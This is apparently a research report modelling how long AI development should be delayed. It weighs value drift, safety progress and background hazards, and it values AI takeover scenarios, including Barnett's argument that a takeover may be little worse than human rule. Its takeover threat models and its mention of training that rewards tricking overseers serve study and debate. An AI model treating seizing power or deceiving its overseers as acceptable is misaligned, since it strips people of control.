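Slow value change shortens the best delay by decades. At 0.2% a year, the example rate from earlier sections, the best delay is a third shorter than with stable values. In an earlier example, a shift of power away from people with good values lowered F by 5%. If that shift took ten years, v would be about 0.5% a year and the best delay would be about 13 years.

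The last column shows how two people can agree on every number and still disagree about a proposal. If v is 1%, the AI Futures Project's ten-year postponement is longer than the best delay, but it still leaves the future nearly 4% better in expectation than launching at once. If v is 2%, it leaves the future about 6% worse.

Launching without a delay also loses less value near the top of the range. At 2% a year, waiting 1.4 years gains only 0.3%. The serious mistake would be to wait 30 years, expecting values to stay stable, when they are actually getting worse by 2% a year. That would lose about a third of the expected value of launching at once.

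The formula for the risk accepted at launch doesn't include today's risk, so people who agree on r and h could agree on how safe a system must be even if they disagree about the launch date. At a 1% yearly loss, they should all be willing to launch at a risk of about 10%. Someone who puts the present risk at 50% will need to wait 16 years for it to fall that far, while someone who puts it at 5% should launch now.

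Bostrom's finding that the best delay is shorter when safety research is either fast or slow also holds here. With v at 1% and a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is 2 years if the risk falls at 5% a year, 7 years at 10%, and 4.5 years at 50%. It is never longer than about 7.25 years at any constant rate of progress. A person who expects a steady 1% yearly loss and a 20% starting risk can therefore reject a 20-year delay as too long without knowing how fast safety research will go. This maximum is about 27 years for v at 0.2% and under 4 years for v at 2%.

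The 2.4% cut-off and the background hazard add up to 2.5% a year, which equals the yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model. A longtermist who expects the future to lose 2.4% of its quality with each year of delay should therefore be about as impatient as someone who counts only people alive today, although they are worried about completely different losses. Predicting such a fast decline is a strong claim. If only half of a value change persists and ε is 1, prevailing values would have to worsen by almost 5% every year.

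### If values are getting better

When values improve, v is negative and offsets the background hazard. An improvement of 0.05% a year lengthens the best delay in the example from 30 years to 37. At 0.1% a year, the improvement fully offsets the hazard. Each further year of delay then adds a little safety with no net loss, so waiting longer is always better and the formula gives no launch date.

That result can't hold forever, because quality has a ceiling. A future worth 10% of the best feasible one would reach 100% after about 460 years of improvement at 0.5% a year. More plausibly, improvement would slow well before then. Suppose that F rises towards a level 20% above its starting value, with the remaining gap closing at 5% a year, so that F rises by 1% in the first year. The best delay is then about 47 years. By that time the launch risk has fallen to 0.2%, and the last decade or so of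 waiting is worthwhile mainly because values are still improving.

MacAskill's long reflection would last much longer, perhaps many centuries. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, each century of reflection carries nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe. Once AI is about as safe as research can make it, another century is worth waiting for only if it makes the future more than about a tenth better. Open debate might achieve that in the first century, but gains that large would probably be harder to achieve by the fifth. His condition that the period be safe as well as stable is important because, if the hazard were ten times lower, an improvement of about 1% a century would be enough.

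### A loss that levels off

In the compounding model, values can always get worse at the same rate. Some changes work like that. For example, each group of leaders in a ruling party might choose successors slightly harsher than itself. But other changes eventually stop. A party that opposes free debate might win power, replace the judges and editors within a few years, and then govern in much the same way for decades.

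For the second kind of change, let the share of quality that remains after T years be

1 − D × (1 − e^(−kT)),

where D is the total loss that the change eventually causes and k is the speed at which it arrives. The yearly loss starts at D × k and shrinks towards zero. The next table sets D at 10% and compares losses that start at the same yearly rate, with the other figures unchanged.

| Loss of quality in the first year, roughly | Best delay if the loss compounds | Best delay if the loss stops at 10% |
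|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 years | 22 years |
| 2% | 1.4 years | 29 years |
| 3% | none | 30 years |

A faster decline shortens the best delay if the loss compounds, but can lengthen it if the loss has a limit, because the damage ends sooner. In the last row, most of the harm arrives within about seven years. After that, each further year of delay adds little loss beyond the background hazard, much as if values had never changed.

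The last row also shows a weakness in comparing gains and losses one year at a time. At the start, another year of delay raises the chance of success by 2.5% but causes a loss of about 3.1%, so the year-by-year rule favours launching at once. A delay of three years or less does lower expected value slightly, but a delay of thirty years raises it by 8%. Binder noted that his rule holds only locally and that waiting long enough can sometimes reverse the answer. In this example, if the loss is limited, immediate launch can be better than a thirty-year delay only if the total loss exceeds about 17%, the break-even loss, d*, for that delay. Below that figure, the thirty-year delay is better however quickly the loss occurs.

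A loss that compounds and one that levels off are hard to tell apart at first. With a loss that starts at 1% a year, F falls by 4.9% in five years if the loss compounds and by 3.9% if it levels off at 10%. After a century, F has fallen by 63% in the first case and 10% in the second. Five years of evidence about how values are changing could therefore fit both patterns. Which pattern is correct would determine whether a long moratorium was worthwhile, but would hardly matter for a delay of a year or two.

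A decline can also start late. If the same careful leaders stay in office for four years and values then worsen by 2% a year, the best delay is exactly four years, compared with 1.4 years when the 2% decline starts immediately. Waiting does very little harm while those leaders remain. By the time they leave, the launch risk has fallen to 13%, and another year of research would reduce it too little to make up for the decline in values.

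### Why a short pause can suit almost everyone

All these calculations assume that safety progress is steady, so they leave out the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists. His scenario with a 20% starting risk can be rerun for someone who cares about the whole future, again with a background hazard of 0.1% and a compounding loss of quality. The pause starts when a system is ready to deploy.

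| Yearly fall in F, v | Best pause after AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 years |
| 0.2% | 6.3 years |
| anywhere from 0.5% to 3.2% | 1.3 years |
| 4% | 8 months |

The best delay stays at 1.3 years over a more than sixfold range of value loss. Another month of research is easily worth the loss while the risk is falling at 25% a year, but not once that rate drops to 5%. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today also gives 1.3 years. So people who fear moral decline, people who fear dying of old age and people who worry about both could all support the same pause, provided that safety research does speed up that much when AGI arrives and slow down that soon afterwards.

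Pessimism about values matters far more to proposals for longer delays. In this scenario, the best delay falls from 33 years with no value loss to 1.3 years with a loss of 0.5% a year.

### When danger depends on technology instead of time

So far, we have assumed that the background hazard stays at 0.1% a year throughout the delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let it depend on which technologies exist. Knowing how to engineer a virus creates what they call state risk, which lasts for as long as a civilisation remains at that level of knowledge without a good defence. If the same inventions will arrive in the same order anyway, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. The total danger is the area under a curve of yearly risk, and a leap forward in technology removes part of that area.

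In one worked example, the yearly risk today is 0.1%, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and all technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years. The jump raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress lowers that chance, because some risk then remains every year and eventually proves fatal. Even going back to 1924 wouldn't help for long, since humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

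The result holds only if advanced technology eventually drives the yearly risk towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The result also assumes that safety measures advance along with other technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, protective policies and tools improve on their own timetable, so speeding up dangerous technology turns survival from possible to impossible. People who want a pause believe that AI is in roughly this position, with capabilities advancing faster than research on how to control them.

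Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing something new. A laboratory might make a fatal mistake with its first sample of a new virus, or a company might lose control of a new AI system on the day it starts running. If doubling the pace of discovery doubles the yearly risk, total risk doesn't change, because the same discoveries take half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because overstretched teams check less, total risk doubles. If it raises the yearly risk by only 41%, total risk falls by 29%. In general, when yearly risk is proportional to speed to the power ζ, total risk is proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. If there is only transition risk, stopping altogether is safest, since nobody takes the remaining steps.

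Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. A passage reproduced in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite when hurrying makes each step more dangerous. 2PM draws the much stronger lesson that waiting doesn't reduce risk and that people can only outrun it. That doesn't follow for AI. In the example with a 20% launch risk, most of the danger lies in a single step, which research done beforehand makes safer.

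State risk is a reason to shorten a delay if other technologies keep advancing. If the background hazard starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the best delay with stable values falls from 30 years to 25. With a 1% yearly loss of quality, the best delay stays close to 7 years, because value change causes most of the expected loss from waiting.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI development. His model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. Existing models create danger every month they are in use,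 and each advance to a stronger model creates more. A pause stops the advances, but existing models keep running.

Gan values an extra month of delay by multiplying the share of later danger that a month's research removes by the danger still ahead, then subtracting the danger from the current model during that month. Early in the period, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so waiting is very valuable. By about month 16, the current model is already dangerous and little remains for new research to protect, so waiting does harm. A one-year pause at the start that moves computing power from capability research to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

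Gan's result that starting the delay immediately is best seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. They disagree about how well early research carries over to later models. Gan finds that an immediate start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best start moves to about month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early on also stops being useful for the later models. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from the finished system, which is close to making both assumptions.

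Slowing down can also increase the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting capability research then raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are around for longer. A complete one-year pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on hurried steps being no more dangerous than slow ones.

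Value change hardly affects the decision about a one-year pause that raises the chance of survival from 25% to 85%. The pause would be worthwhile unless it lowered the quality of the future by about 70% or more.

Values, too, can change with time or with technology. Elections, retirements and deaths happen as time passes, so a longer delay includes more of them. Other changes depend on technical progress, as when a company gains political power with each stronger system it builds and uses that power badly. If the steps between now and the launch will lower F by 10% in total, whether they take five years or fifty, the loss is the same for every launch date. Then v is zero, and the best delay in the main example is again 30 years. But if living with existing AI systems worsens people's values, because those systems flatter them or isolate them from one another, a pause at the present level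 prolongs the exposure. If this loss is 1% a year, the best delay is again 7 years.

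## What a takeover would be worth, and whose lives count

In the calculations so far, an AI takeover is a total loss. MacAskill and Trammell doubt that many takeovers would be worth exactly nothing, and some people doubt that one would be much worse than continued human rule. If they are right, delaying AI to prevent a takeover achieves less than it seemed to and justifies less damage to human values.

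"Takeover" here has the fairly narrow meaning used in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*: AI systems that badly defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, rather than buying it from people through deals that the AIs then keep. A country that chose to share power with AI after fifty years of debate would not have undergone a takeover.

### The break-even loss when a takeover has value

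Let M be the expected value of a future controlled by AI that does not share human aims, on the same scale as F. Launching now is worth S × F + (1 − S) × M. Waiting pays if

(S + ΔS) × F × (1 − d) + (1 − S − ΔS) × M > S × F + (1 − S) × M.

When F is above zero, this rearranges to

d < [ΔS / (S + ΔS)] × (1 − M/F).

This formula, also new to this report, multiplies the earlier break-even loss by the share of a human future's value that a takeover would destroy. The table applies it to a delay that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%.

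| Value of a takeover, M | Break-even loss, d* |
|---|---|
| As bad as F is good | 22% |
| Zero | 11.1% |
| A tenth of F | 10% |
| Three tenths of F | 7.8% |
| Half of F | 5.6% |
| Equal to F | 0% |

If M is greater than F, preventing takeovers makes the future worse in expectation, and a delay is worthwhile only if it also improves human values.

A higher M also shortens the best delay. In the main example of the previous section, the launch risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year. If M is half of F, the best delay with stable values is 23 years instead of 30. If F falls by 1% a year, the same change in M shortens the best delay from 7 years to about 11 months. The first extra year of research still removes two percentage points of takeover risk, but on a scale where F is 100, that now saves only one point of value. Worse values and other catastrophes take away about 0.9 points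 in the same year.

M could also be negative if a worthless AI took space that aliens would have used well. Forethought estimates about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Suppose that aliens would use 50 of every 100 galaxies within our reach if we never left Earth, and would split those 50 evenly with us if we did. A human civilisation would then use 75 galaxies but take 25 of them from the aliens, for a net gain of 50. A worthless AI would also take 75, but it would create no value with them, so the result would be a net loss of 25. M is therefore minus half of F, and d* rises from 11.1% to 16.7%. However, people should still tolerate the same decline in how well humans use their own galaxies, because 16.7% of the net gain of 50 equals 11.1% of the 75 galaxies that humans would run.

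### Barnett's argument that takeover is replacement

Matthew Barnett, whose account of the standard case for delay appears at the start of this report, thinks that case relies on an unstated preference for the human species. His argument has four premises.

1. The astronomical waste argument concerns disasters that leave no civilisation behind, such as an asteroid that destroys all complex life.
2. An AI takeover would leave a civilisation behind, because AI systems able to defeat humanity could go on to settle the galaxies themselves.
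3. An impartial utilitarian cares about well-being or satisfied preferences, whichever species has them.
4. Nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would contain less of these than a human one.

The clear threat from a takeover is therefore to the lives of the people alive at the time, and their interest in avoiding it competes with their interest in getting AI's medical benefits soon.

The claim about a surviving civilisation is plausible for most takeovers people worry about, since an AI that could defeat every army could probably run an economy. It fails for some accidents, because a much weaker system connected to nuclear weapons could do enormous damage without being able to build anything afterwards.

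Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. One argument for it is that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive worm more than 500 million years ago. If it arose twice in such different brains, it may arise in sophisticated AI too. Many theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, whatever the mind is made of. Finally, AI systems learn from human writing, so they will probably pick up human ideas of what is good even if they don't end up with human preferences.

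Barnett adds that human preferences often conflict with maximizing well-being. Few people are utilitarians. Most of the animals people breed are raised for food, and many people would rather leave wild habitats alone than reduce the suffering in them. Rich societies are having fewer children, while a total utilitarian would usually want more people with good lives. An AI without these preferences could produce more well-being than humans would, even if it cared about well-being only a little.

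He also compares a takeover to the ordinary way each generation replaces the last. Everyone now alive will die anyway and leave the world to people with different values. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a post asking effective altruists for their best case that AI threatens human existence, Barnett (2023) wrote that today's values "would drift dramatically over time even if the human species remained". He thought he might well identify more closely with an AI trained to imitate him than with humanity as a whole.

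Later in that discussion, Barnett gave rough numbers for four futures, saying he had not thought much about the exact figures. If AI shares human aims, the future is worth 100 if it arrives tomorrow and 50 if it arrives in a century. If AI doesn't share those aims, the future is worth 15 if it arrives tomorrow and 25 if it arrives in a century. Taken at face value, these numbers rule out a century's delay for almost anyone. Even if the delay made takeover impossible, the future would be worth only 50, and an immediate launch has a higher expected value than that unless the risk of takeover exceeds 59%.

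A fall from 100 to 50 over a century is about 0.7% a year, one of the few figures anyone has given for the yearly loss from waiting. But it isn't a clean estimate of v, because much of Barnett's loss comes from the disappearance of the people, communities and values that exist now, which he says he cares about. His attachment to them probably also helps explain why he values an immediate takeover at only 15, even though he thinks an impartial utilitarian might be roughly indifferent to it.

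### Why an AI that seized power might do worse

Some people fear a takeover without being attached to the human species. In a reply to Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt said that he cares about how the resources of the far future get used, but that hardly any of them would support literal humans in his ideal future. He would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, which he thought would achieve 50% to 90% of the value of human control. He put the figure at 10% to 30% for AI systems that had taken over. If delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, that range gives a break-even loss of 7.8% to 10%, not far below the 11.1% for a worthless takeover.

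Greenblatt rates these AI systems below aliens partly because they would have seized power against their developers' wishes, which is evidence that training went wrong. He imagines training that rewards an AI for tricking its overseers and for pursuing reward ruthlessly. Barnett finds it odd to trust aliens more than systems trained on human data, and points out that humans deceive one another too.

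Tom Davidson considers the same evidence in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He expects future AI to be kinder on average than people are, because developers reward kindness and can watch nearly everything a system does, whereas evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty. But he is much less certain about AI values than about human ones, so learning that an AI had seized power should lower his opinion of it a good deal. He thinks this effect is limited, because a takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI accept human control, and they might fail at that while still giving it decent aims.

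Davidson's optimism depends partly on how AI systems behaved when he wrote. He warns that later systems may learn mostly from automatically graded tasks, which could leave them with drives such as finishing on schedule or writing tidy code. He thinks AI with such drives could waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value by human standards.

Even someone who knows nothing about what an AI will want also has a statistical reason to expect less from a future it controls. Suppose a million sets of values are possible and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans stay in control and each set gets an equal share of the future, yours gets a thousandth. If an AI's values are drawn at random from the full million, the expected share for yours is a millionth. Ignorance about AI values therefore doesn't make the two futures equally good. The example exaggerates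 the gap, because the values of an AI trained on human writing would not be random. Barnett would also say that the values of future human generations are a new draw. But they are drawn from a much narrower range, since those people will feel pain and affection as we do and grow up among people who remember us.

The value of a takeover may depend heavily on whether whoever is in charge tries to create good lives. An AI built for useful work might resemble an automated drinks company, expanding across the stars in pursuit of something like profit. Its workers might be conscious and enjoy their work, but nobody would be trying to make their lives go well, so the future would probably contain far less good than if someone were. If pain made them work better, the company would have no reason to spare them, and M could be well below zero. Barnett replies that happiness is just as valuable when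 its causes are selfish. That is true of each happy being, but a civilisation that wants only its own members' comfort has little reason to create trillions more happy beings.

These replies make it likely that an AI that seized power would do considerably worse than humans, though they don't show that its future would be worthless. The break-even loss changes fairly little if the takeover is mediocre rather than worthless. Barnett's argument substantially weakens the case for delay only if M is at least about half of F.

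Davidson leans towards thinking that a human coup could be even worse than an AI takeover, because the people most willing to seize the world are unusually likely to be callous, vengeful or sadistic, and more likely than an AI to make huge mistakes. Suppose that a delay prevents ten AI takeovers in a hundred worlds, each worth 30% of F, but causes five dictatorships, each worth 10% of F. The break-even loss for the remaining human futures is then 2.9%, compared with 7.8% if the delay caused no dictatorships.

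### Studying AI values before giving up control

Barnett argues that uncertainty about AI values counts neither for nor against delay. AI values could turn out better than human values, in which case delay would prolong the influence of the worse ones. But this symmetry disappears if people can learn more before they choose.

Suppose M is equally likely to be 20% or 180% of F. Its average equals F, so the formula gives a break-even loss of zero. But if a delay let researchers discover which figure is right, people could hand over control in the good case and keep it in the bad one, raising the expected value to 140% of F. Even a one-in-ten chance of learning the answer and acting on it would raise expected value by 4%. A takeover removes that choice, because an AI that has seized all power is unlikely to give it back if its values prove to be bad.

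Research could also make takeovers less bad without settling whether AI or humans would make better rulers. Developers might learn to train systems that are less spiteful, or more inclined to make peace with rivals than to threaten them. If a delay raised M from 15% to 25% of F, as in Barnett's figures, and raised survival from 80% to 90%, the break-even loss would be 10.6%, compared with 9.4% without the improvement in M.

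Barnett doubts that people would use the time so well. Companies and governments might spend it making AI more obedient to whoever already holds power. Enforcing the pause could also require extensive surveillance and coercion. He accepts that a short period of known length, devoted to improving AI, could be useful if it came without these harms.

If human values are getting worse, the people who decide after the delay whether to share power with AI will be affected by that decline. If they had become too tribal to share power with any AI, however kind, knowing more about AI values would achieve nothing. Anyone who expects a sharp decline should therefore also expect less benefit from the research.

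### Fear of human drift and fear of AI

The break-even formula can also be written as a comparison between two losses. If a takeover destroys a share m of a human future's value, where m = 1 − M/F, waiting pays if

d / m < ΔS / (S + ΔS).

If delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, it is worthwhile only if the decline in human values does less than a ninth of the damage that a takeover would do. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so someone who expects a 9% loss from human drift and a 90% loss from takeover should make the same decision as someone who expects 2% and 20%.

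This creates a problem for people who worry about human drift but are relaxed about AI. Suppose someone expects a decade of drift to lower the future's value by 5%, and a takeover to lower it by only 20%. They should reject the delay, because the ratio of the two losses is a quarter. But they have to explain why an AI that defied its makers would be only four times as damaging as ten years of ordinary change among people who mostly share a language, a biology and a history. Perhaps AI trained on today's writing will preserve today's values better than a movement that wins power in 2038. That is a reasonable hope for AI that stays under control, but it is harder to hold for AI that seized power, since something in its training must have gone wrong.

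If even a small departure from human values would ruin the future under AI, it might ruin the future under humans too. This is a problem for people who regard any AI takeover as a total loss but dismiss drift in human values. They can answer that our descendants will share our feelings and can argue one another out of mistakes. History only partly supports this answer. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a doctrine five hundred years ago, so a utilitarian who expects humans in 2500 to share their values is relying on a fairly recent tradition.

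Someone can think both losses are small without contradicting themselves, but they won't learn much from the ratio. For them, the long-run future gives little reason to prefer either launch date, and the deaths that would occur during a delay may be the deciding factor.

### Which lives the calculation counts

The weight of those deaths depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and AI might have prevented some of those deaths. A total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, counts each of these deaths, but they hardly affect the total because nearly all the weight goes to S, F and M.

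A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, 680 million deaths during a ten-year delay are a loss of about 8.3% of everyone alive. If AI would have saved all of them and a takeover would kill everyone, the delay would have to raise the chance of survival from 80% to 87.2% to break even. This calculation leaves out the future lives in other galaxies that extinction would prevent, and how good life there would be in a million years.

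Value change can still matter to someone with this view. If Bostrom is right that people alive at a successful launch might live for about 1,400 years, they would spend most of that time under whatever values the launch established. If a decade of decline made those long lives 2% less good, the delay would have to raise the chance of survival to 89.0%. The worse values need to last only for centuries to have this effect, so Hanson's doubts about permanent lock-in are a weaker objection here than on a total view.

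In his 2023 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt put a longtermist's threshold at 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points a year, in line with the figures discussed earlier. He guessed that ordinary people's threshold might be about three times as high, because they care a lot about avoiding the collapse of society but don't seem to care much about living far longer. He added that they might never want to build the AI if the risk couldn't be brought below 20%. The threshold would be about 1 percentage point a year for someone who counts only living people and sees rapidly diminishing value in wealth beyond a present-day American's or in life beyond 500 years. He expected all of them to make fairly similar decisions in most cases.

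He found pure person-affecting views very implausible, since they imply that the torture of any number of future people doesn't matter. He also noticed that the distant future could still be important on these views. If each addition to living people's happiness were equally valuable, the best plan might be to fill the galaxies with happy copies of them. People who hold person-affecting views don't usually want that, so he suspected that the real disagreement is about diminishing returns. Someone who thinks the first good century of a life matters far more than the ten-thousandth will give up little of the first century to gain the later ones.

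Some people value the survival of the human species for its own sake. Barnett suspects that a great many effective altruists would let 90% of people die, for example of aging, to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, which he attributes to excessive concern for the species. Someone who valued only the species' survival would give S enormous weight but would have little reason to fear value change, because humans could survive for a billion years under a cruel government as easily as under a kind one. The argument that delay is bad because values may worsen should therefore not persuade the people Barnett thinks are most attached to delay.

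Barnett would also give the far future less weight because nobody can predict it. Greenblatt preferred to separate what people value from what they can foresee, and thought unpredictability might reduce his influence on the very distant future to 10% or 1% of what it would otherwise be. This reduction doesn't change d* if it applies equally to survival and quality. It gives deaths during the delay more weight relative to both, but on a total view the future is so large that even 1% of it outweighs them.

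Suffering-focused views, which give the prevention of suffering priority over the creation of happiness, can change the sign of F. An enormous future with mostly happy inhabitants might still contain more suffering than Earth has ever seen, and on some of these views that would make it worse than an empty universe. Since d* works only when F is positive, the tolerated loss then has to be stated in points, L:

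L < ΔS × (F − M) / (S + ΔS).

Suppose that F is −10 and that M is −30 because the AI is indifferent to pain. A delay that raises survival from 80% to 90% is then worthwhile as long as worse values lower F by less than 2.2 points. But if the AI would fill space with machines that feel nothing, M is zero and human survival is the worse outcome. The same delay would then be worthwhile only if it improved human values enough to raise F by at least 1.1 points. For someone who thinks F is negative, whether AI would create minds that suffer matters more than whether it would share human aims.

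### Worse by whose standard?

An estimate of value change also depends on who is judging. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more if advanced AI arrives after a medium wait than after a long one, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's gain influence during a long wait. Going from a medium wait to a long one would therefore lower the future's value by 35% to 47%. If the chance of survival started at 50% and takeovers were worthless, a delay with that effect would have to raise it to between 78% and 95% to break even. The estimate compares worlds in which AI arrives at different times, so the effect of a deliberate pause could be quite different. The paper also estimates that a medium wait is 30% to 50% better than a short one, because a very early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

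A Chinese official could accept every forecast in that analysis and still think the future improves with a longer wait. Whether a change makes the future worse can depend heavily on the standard used to judge it. In the earlier example, one group's power in a society falls from 60% to 54%. Suppose that group is liberals and everyone else is traditionalists, and that each uses its own share of resources and sees no value in what the other does. The table shows how this shift looks by four standards.

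| Standard | Change in the future's value |
|---|---|
| A liberal's own values | 10% fall |
| A traditionalist's own values | 15% rise |
| Today's values, with each group weighted by its present power | 2.3% fall |
| The values of someone 70% confident they would side with the liberals after reflection | 4.4% fall |

Judging by today's prevailing values is biased towards whatever most people in power already believe. A growing movement against the slave trade might have counted as a decline by the prevailing values of Britain in 1780. Someone who adopts this standard has no reason to hope for moral progress during a delay, because any shift towards a view that few people hold now will look like a loss.

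People can avoid that problem by judging the future by their own values, as most probably do. Each person can then use the calculation to decide what to support, but it can't settle a negotiation between liberals and traditionalists, who agree on how power will shift but disagree about whether that is a loss.

A third option is to ask what a person would value after learning more and thinking for a long time. Greenblatt describes his own aims in roughly this way. This standard allows for progress and for the possibility that one's present views are wrong, but nobody knows in advance what they would conclude. In the example, someone who is only 50% confident that they would side with the liberals after reflection should expect no loss from the shift. If different people would reach different conclusions, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, the answer still depends on who is reflecting.

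People should judge AI by the same standard they apply to changes in human values, whichever standard they choose. Barnett asks people who say that AI would make the future worse "by our lights" whether they mean their own values, those of everyone now alive, or those of humans in general. Suppose someone judges AI by present tastes but assumes that any change among humans is what reflection would have recommended. They will overstate the damage from a takeover relative to the damage from human drift, and will accept longer delays than either standard would justify if applied to both AI and humans.

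## Uncertain direction, linked risks and the power to end a delay

Once people have chosen a standard for judging values, they still have to forecast whether a delay will make values worse by that standard. Most of the calculations so far make three doubtful assumptions: that values will decline, that survival and the quality of the future are unrelated, and that whoever starts a delay can decide how long it lasts.

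### Uncertainty is not yet an expected loss

Suppose a ten-year delay is equally likely to raise or lower F, the quality of the future, by 10%. The expected value of F then stays the same, so if the delay also raises survival from 80% to 90%, it is worth as much as it would be if values didn't change. Someone who opposes the delay because nobody can predict the values of 2040 therefore also needs a reason to expect more loss than gain. Even then, a slight imbalance may not be enough. If the 10% loss had a 60% chance and the 10% gain a 40% chance, the expected loss would be 2%, far below the 11.1% at which this delay breaks even.

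Changes in who holds power don't always cancel out the way changes in F do. In an earlier example, the majority decided everything, and people with good values were expected to hold 60% of the power, with a typical error of 5 points. They kept their majority about 98% of the time. If a longer wait doubles the typical error to 10 points, they keep it only 84% of the time, and F falls by about 14% even though their expected share is still 60%.

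The same uncertainty helps people who start out behind. If people with good values expect to hold 40% of the power, doubling the typical error in that forecast raises their chance of a majority from about 2% to 16%. So someone who thinks good values are narrowly in charge has reason to fear an unpredictable delay, while someone who thinks they are losing has reason to welcome it. But if each group just uses its own share of resources, the possible gains and losses cancel out whether good values start ahead or behind. When shares change at random, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so a delay must be four times as long to double it. This uncertainty is mainly a concern for delays of several decades.

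### Are present values unusually good?

Value drift would cause an expected loss if present values were unusually good and tended to drift back towards an average. In a 2019 comment under *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a user posting as kbog applied this reasoning to effective altruists. Better values than theirs may exist, but kbog saw no reason to expect drift towards those values, and expected a return to more ordinary ones. The same reasoning applies to the heads of an AI company or a government. A delay makes the values behind the launch worse on average if these leaders are more conscientious than their likely successors, and better if they are more reckless.

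Some writers think whole societies are in this position. According to *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, benevolence towards people of other races and nations is recent and rare, and for most of history people admired those who conquered and dominated others. *Is Democracy a Fad?* applies similar reasoning to governments. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Democracy in ancient Greece disappeared after a couple of centuries. The essay estimates a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now.

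These predictions cover centuries, while a delay might last ten years. If that four-in-five chance were spread evenly over the thousand years, each decade would account for only 0.8 percentage points. The next table is a new calculation of the effect of a gradual return to an average half as good as the present.

| Time for half the gap to close | Loss of F after 10 years | Loss of F after 100 years |
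|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 12% | 47% |
| 100 years | 3.3% | 25% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 6.5% |

Only the fastest of these declines would cancel out the benefit of a ten-year delay that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, so someone can believe that the present is a brief golden age and still support the delay.

The reason for the decline matters as well as its speed. *Is Democracy a Fad?* draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites accept elections. Landowners had much to fear from voters, who could easily divide up their estates. Factory owners have less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also need educated workers, and they lose money when those workers strike. Automation could reverse all of this. If machines do the work and put down protests, ordinary people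 have nothing left to withhold. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly argues that democracy depends on unusual conditions which may not last.

If automation is what threatens democracy, a pause at today's level of AI delays the threat by keeping people's labour valuable for longer. A slowdown that let companies automate most jobs and then held back superintelligence for thirty years would be much worse, because superintelligence would arrive after ordinary people had lost their bargaining power.

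Robin Hanson describes a different kind of return to normal in *This is the Dream Time*. People in rich societies can afford beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. Hanson expects this to end, because groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, will eventually outgrow everyone else. Incomes would then fall to near subsistence unless some central power prevented it. But he is writing about distant descendants, perhaps a million years away. He expects them to be basically happy, so a utilitarian might not regard the change as a decline.

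The last few centuries also support the opposite forecast. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* is not especially hopeful overall, but it counts historical progress as a reason for hope because people's stated values have improved along with their behaviour. *Considerations* adds that most past claims of civilisational decline were wrong, and that kind and trustworthy groups can outcompete aggressive ones because they cooperate better. The draft post *Balancing safety and waste* argues that progress is fairly reliable while humans stay in charge, because people unhappy with a system keep pushing against it. It notes that many of the last century's authoritarian regimes collapsed or became more tolerable.

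Both sides are extrapolating from a single history. Two centuries of improvement could be the start of a lasting trend or a temporary departure from the norm. Some departures fade, including bad ones such as witch-hunting, which spread across Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Others last, as Christianity and Islam have. A commenter on *Is Democracy a Fad?* pointed out that nobody had counted how often two-century trends reverse, and suggested building a database of them. Without one, a confident forecast in either direction is hard to justify, especially for a period as short as ten years.

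### How a delay could raise the quality of the future

Michael Dickens thinks delaying AI would be valuable even if AI were certain to do what its owners wanted. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, he lists dangers that would remain, including coups, mistreatment of animals and digital minds, and moral mistakes that nobody notices. He thinks that solving them one at a time is a poor plan because leaving even one unsolved could be catastrophic, and that a pause would give people more time to work on all of them.

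An earlier section showed that losses multiply when several separate things must all go right, and gains do too. Suppose society must solve five separate problems and has a 60% chance of solving each. If a delay raises each chance to 63%, the chance of solving all five rises by 28%, which would make the delay worthwhile even if it did not improve the chance of survival. If worse leadership lowers each chance to 57%, the chance of solving all five falls by 23%.

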